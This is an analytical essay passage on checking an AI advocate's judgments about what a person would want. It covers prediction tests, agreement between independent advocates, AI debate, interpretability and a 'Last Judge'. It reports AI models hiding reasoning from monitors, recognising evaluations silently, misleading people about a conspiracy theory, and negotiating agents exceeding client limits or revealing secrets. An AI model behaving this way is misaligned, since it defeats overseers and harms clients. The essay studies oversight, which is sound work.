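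Suppose 90 out of 100 such predictions are correct. The advocate's accuracy over many more questions of the same kind might be somewhat higher or lower than 90%, because luck affects any sample. A standard 95% interval includes every long-run accuracy p that fits the result reasonably well, meaning that

|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

This holds for p between roughly 83% and 94%, so the designer can be fairly confident that the advocate will do about this well on similar questions.

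The calculation treats the predictions as 100 separate tests. If they came in 20 groups of five, and the advocate was always right or wrong about a whole group, there would be only 20 tests. Getting 18 of those right gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. The advocate also shouldn't choose the questions, since it could pick the ones it found easy.

A score of 90 means little without a baseline. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, even an AI given no information about a person got 65% right. A standard economic model given only the person's earlier choices got 75%, about the same as the AI given those choices.

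Suppose a rule that predicts what most informed lawyers would choose gets 85 of Maya's 100 choices right. The advocate and the rule disagree on 15 of the questions, each of which has two possible answers. The advocate is right on 10 of these and the rule on 5. If a coin toss decided each of the 15, the advocate would be right on 10 or more about 15% of the time. The test has shown that the advocate is good at predicting informed lawyers, but not that it predicts Maya's own choices much better than the rule does.

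Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about distant extrapolations. All 100 predictions are about facts that someone can explain to Maya as she is now. If the advocate predicts what she would want after centuries of study, or with a much better brain, nobody can carry out step 2. Two advocates could both score 90 on the questions Maya can answer, even if one is excellent at the distant questions and the other only guesses. The test is more useful for ruling advocates out, because one that can't predict how she will react to a contract clause has no claim to know what she would think after centuries of study.

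### Predicting later views from earlier records

A designer can test somewhat longer extrapolations by using the past. The advocate receives Maya's messages and diaries up to the age of 25 and predicts what she thinks at 35. Nobody has to wait ten years for the answer, and the advocate can't have influenced her views, because it didn't exist when they changed. The test also includes changes that no briefing could produce, such as those that came from practising law.

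The designer would have to make sure that nothing written after she turned 25 had reached the advocate. Its predictions could then be compared with a simple rule that she never changes her mind. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded opinions changed over the next ten years, and the advocate predicted 15 changes, 9 of them correctly. It would be right about 83 opinions and the rule about 80, so its overall score would look unimpressive even though it had foreseen nearly half of the changes.

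More basically, a later view is not always better informed. Maya might have been more generous at 25 and then become cynical through overwork. An advocate that predicted this would have forecast well, but it wouldn't have identified what she would want with better information and reasoning. The designer could count only the changes that she attributes to something she learned, though people don't always explain their own changes accurately.

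The result also depends on when someone asks her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an AI's influence on a person partly by "reflective endorsement", which is how far the person, looking back, supports the course their life has taken. Endorsement is low if they would now prefer some readily available change to that course. By this measure, Maya could endorse her career at 45 and reject it at 60. The measure also can't show which option is better when a choice would change her, such as whether to have a child, because she might endorse either life afterwards.

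### Agreement between separately built advocates

Several companies could each build an advocate for Maya from the same records without seeing one another's work. If they all reached the same conclusion, that conclusion would be less likely to be the result of one company's mistake.

How much less likely depends on whether the advocates make the same mistakes. Suppose there are three, each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions:

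| How the advocates make mistakes | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 98.5% |
| Together on one question in ten, otherwise independently | 86% |
| Always together | 80% |

Language models have learned from much of the same text, and their developers train them towards similar ideas of a good answer, so they are unlikely to be completely independent. Fell found that agents for different people were much more alike than the people were. For example, all the agents supported lower energy prices for poor households, but some of the people did not. These agents all ran on one model, but Fell notes that other researchers have found the same tendency in many models.

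The agents matched their owners best on questions where the owners mostly agreed with one another. An agent needs to know very little about an individual to answer such a question. Three advocates might therefore agree about Maya because they all have the same picture of a lawyer in her thirties. A designer could test for this by giving them another lawyer's records. If they still recommended turning down the partnership, their agreement would be weak evidence about Maya herself.

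Disagreement is easier to interpret. If the three advocates have the same records but give different answers, either at least one of them is wrong or the question has no settled answer. Maya should know this before she acts on any of their answers.

### Debate between AIs

Maya could also listen to two AIs argue for opposite conclusions about what she would want. Ideally, each will expose the weak points in the other's argument, so that she can judge a dispute she couldn't have worked through alone. If one AI says partners at her firm can leave whenever they like, the other can show her the clause that restricts when they can leave.

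The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. A good rebuttal can therefore reverse a persuasive AI's effect on belief.

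This was not a debate, however, because the participants knew which side had misled them and the first AI had no chance to reply. In a real debate, nobody could tell Maya which AI to distrust. Some of the second conversation's effect may also have come from having the last word. To find out, a designer would have to repeat the debate with the order reversed, but Maya would already have heard the arguments.

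The two sides also need to be equally matched. An AI that delivers more information tends to win, so a slightly more capable debater could win with a worse conclusion, though limiting the length of replies would reduce this advantage. Even an evenly matched debate works best when the dispute depends on something she can check. If the AIs debate whether she would come to love teaching, both can find memories that support their side, and her verdict will show which story she found more appealing. The AIs could also share a false assumption about her that neither has any reason to attack.

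### Looking inside the model

An advocate's explanation might leave out what really led to its conclusion. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity directly, which could show a designer some of what is missing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is becoming more urgent because developers can often catch problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

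*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method uses two copies of the model. One describes a piece of the original model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed for the reconstruction.

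The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their gender or occupation. This could show whether the advocate had advised Maya to refuse the partnership because of what she had told it or because it had classed her as a woman likely to have children. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method also revealed that the model sometimes recognised it was being evaluated without saying so. This matters for every other check here, because an advocate that recognised a test might behave better during it than afterwards.

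The training rewards descriptions for helping the copy reconstruct the activity and doesn't directly reward them for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm their findings with other methods. Lindsey thinks tools that turn internal activity into text are promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A designer also can't count on a complete account of how an advocate reached its conclusion. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Even a perfect tool would show only what the advocate had inferred about Maya and how it used those inferences, and an advocate with no hidden motives could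 still be wrong about her.

### Why an agreement doesn't certify the agent

An advocate's actions are easier to check when its client has given it written limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models as negotiators for simulated clients in matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The 1,764 scenarios paired each of 252 situations with each of seven tactics by the other side, and the main results come from a test set of 1,435 of these scenarios.

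Liu took five duties from the law on human agents. The main score used three of them: staying within the client's limits, getting approval where the client required it, and keeping the client's secrets. To succeed, an agent had to reach an acceptable agreement, or make no agreement if an acceptable one was impossible, without breaching any of these duties. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of the scenarios, while a simple program written for the test succeeded in 92%.

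The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% involved at least one breach. The share was 18% for the best model and 96% for the worst. In one case, a client wanted a credit from an internet provider and would accept no less than $145. The provider offered $140. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and the provider settled at $145. If she saw only the result, she might well be pleased with it, since it was within her limit.

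Such disclosures hurt the client's result by design, because the simulated opponent always exploited them. When Liu added one sentence to the simple program's messages that revealed the client's limit, the program's average gain beyond that limit fell from 70% of what was achievable to zero. Real opponents might not exploit disclosures as fully. The test also left out the leading commercial models, which may be more careful.

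Models that reached more agreements also tended to represent their clients more faithfully, so the rate of agreement is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that any particular agreement is good. In some situations the client raised the minimum during the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements reached after such a change satisfied only the old minimum. An advocate relying on what it knew about Maya last year could make the same kind of mistake.

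Liu's program could detect these breaches because every client had an exact limit and every message was recorded. With a similar log, we could check whether Maya's advocate had revealed the lowest salary she would accept, but not whether she was right to want the job.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered a check on the outcome as a whole. Before setting an AI irrevocably in motion, its programmers could appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the future the AI would bring about. The judge could only approve that future or stop the AI, and could not redesign the future to suit their own tastes.

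He worries that a good future would shock the judge too. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be horrified that the federal government had imposed the abolition of slavery on every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from marriage between black and white people. He thinks something about even a good far future is bound to horrify us in the same way, because moral improvement will have changed practices we now take for granted. He asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future".

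Suppose 80% of the futures a judge might see are good, and the judge approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved future then has a 92% chance of being good, but a rejected one still has a 67% chance, so most rejections would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a bad outcome would be permanent. But Arbital's warning against trying again too often also applies here. If the programmers showed the judge ten different bad futures, and the judge had an independent 20% chance of approving each, there would be an 89% chance of approving at least one.

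Yudkowsky didn't decide whether a Last Judge would be necessary. He regarded both looking at the result and not looking as serious decisions, and expected a better theory of safe AI to settle the question. His general rule was to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do", and he warned that parts that work well separately may fail together. An advocate could therefore pass separate tests of its predictions and its honesty and still need a test of the two combined.

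Maya could act as Last Judge for her own life. Her advocate might show her a day from the life it was guiding her towards, in which she is 60, lives in a religious community and has given away most of her money. She might reject that life out of horror, even though the older Maya would be deeply content. She might also accept it only because the advocate had chosen a good day and described it well. If she moved towards that life one year at a time, she could stop whenever she disliked the next step. But gradual change could also lead her to a bad life if no single step shocked her enough to make her stop.
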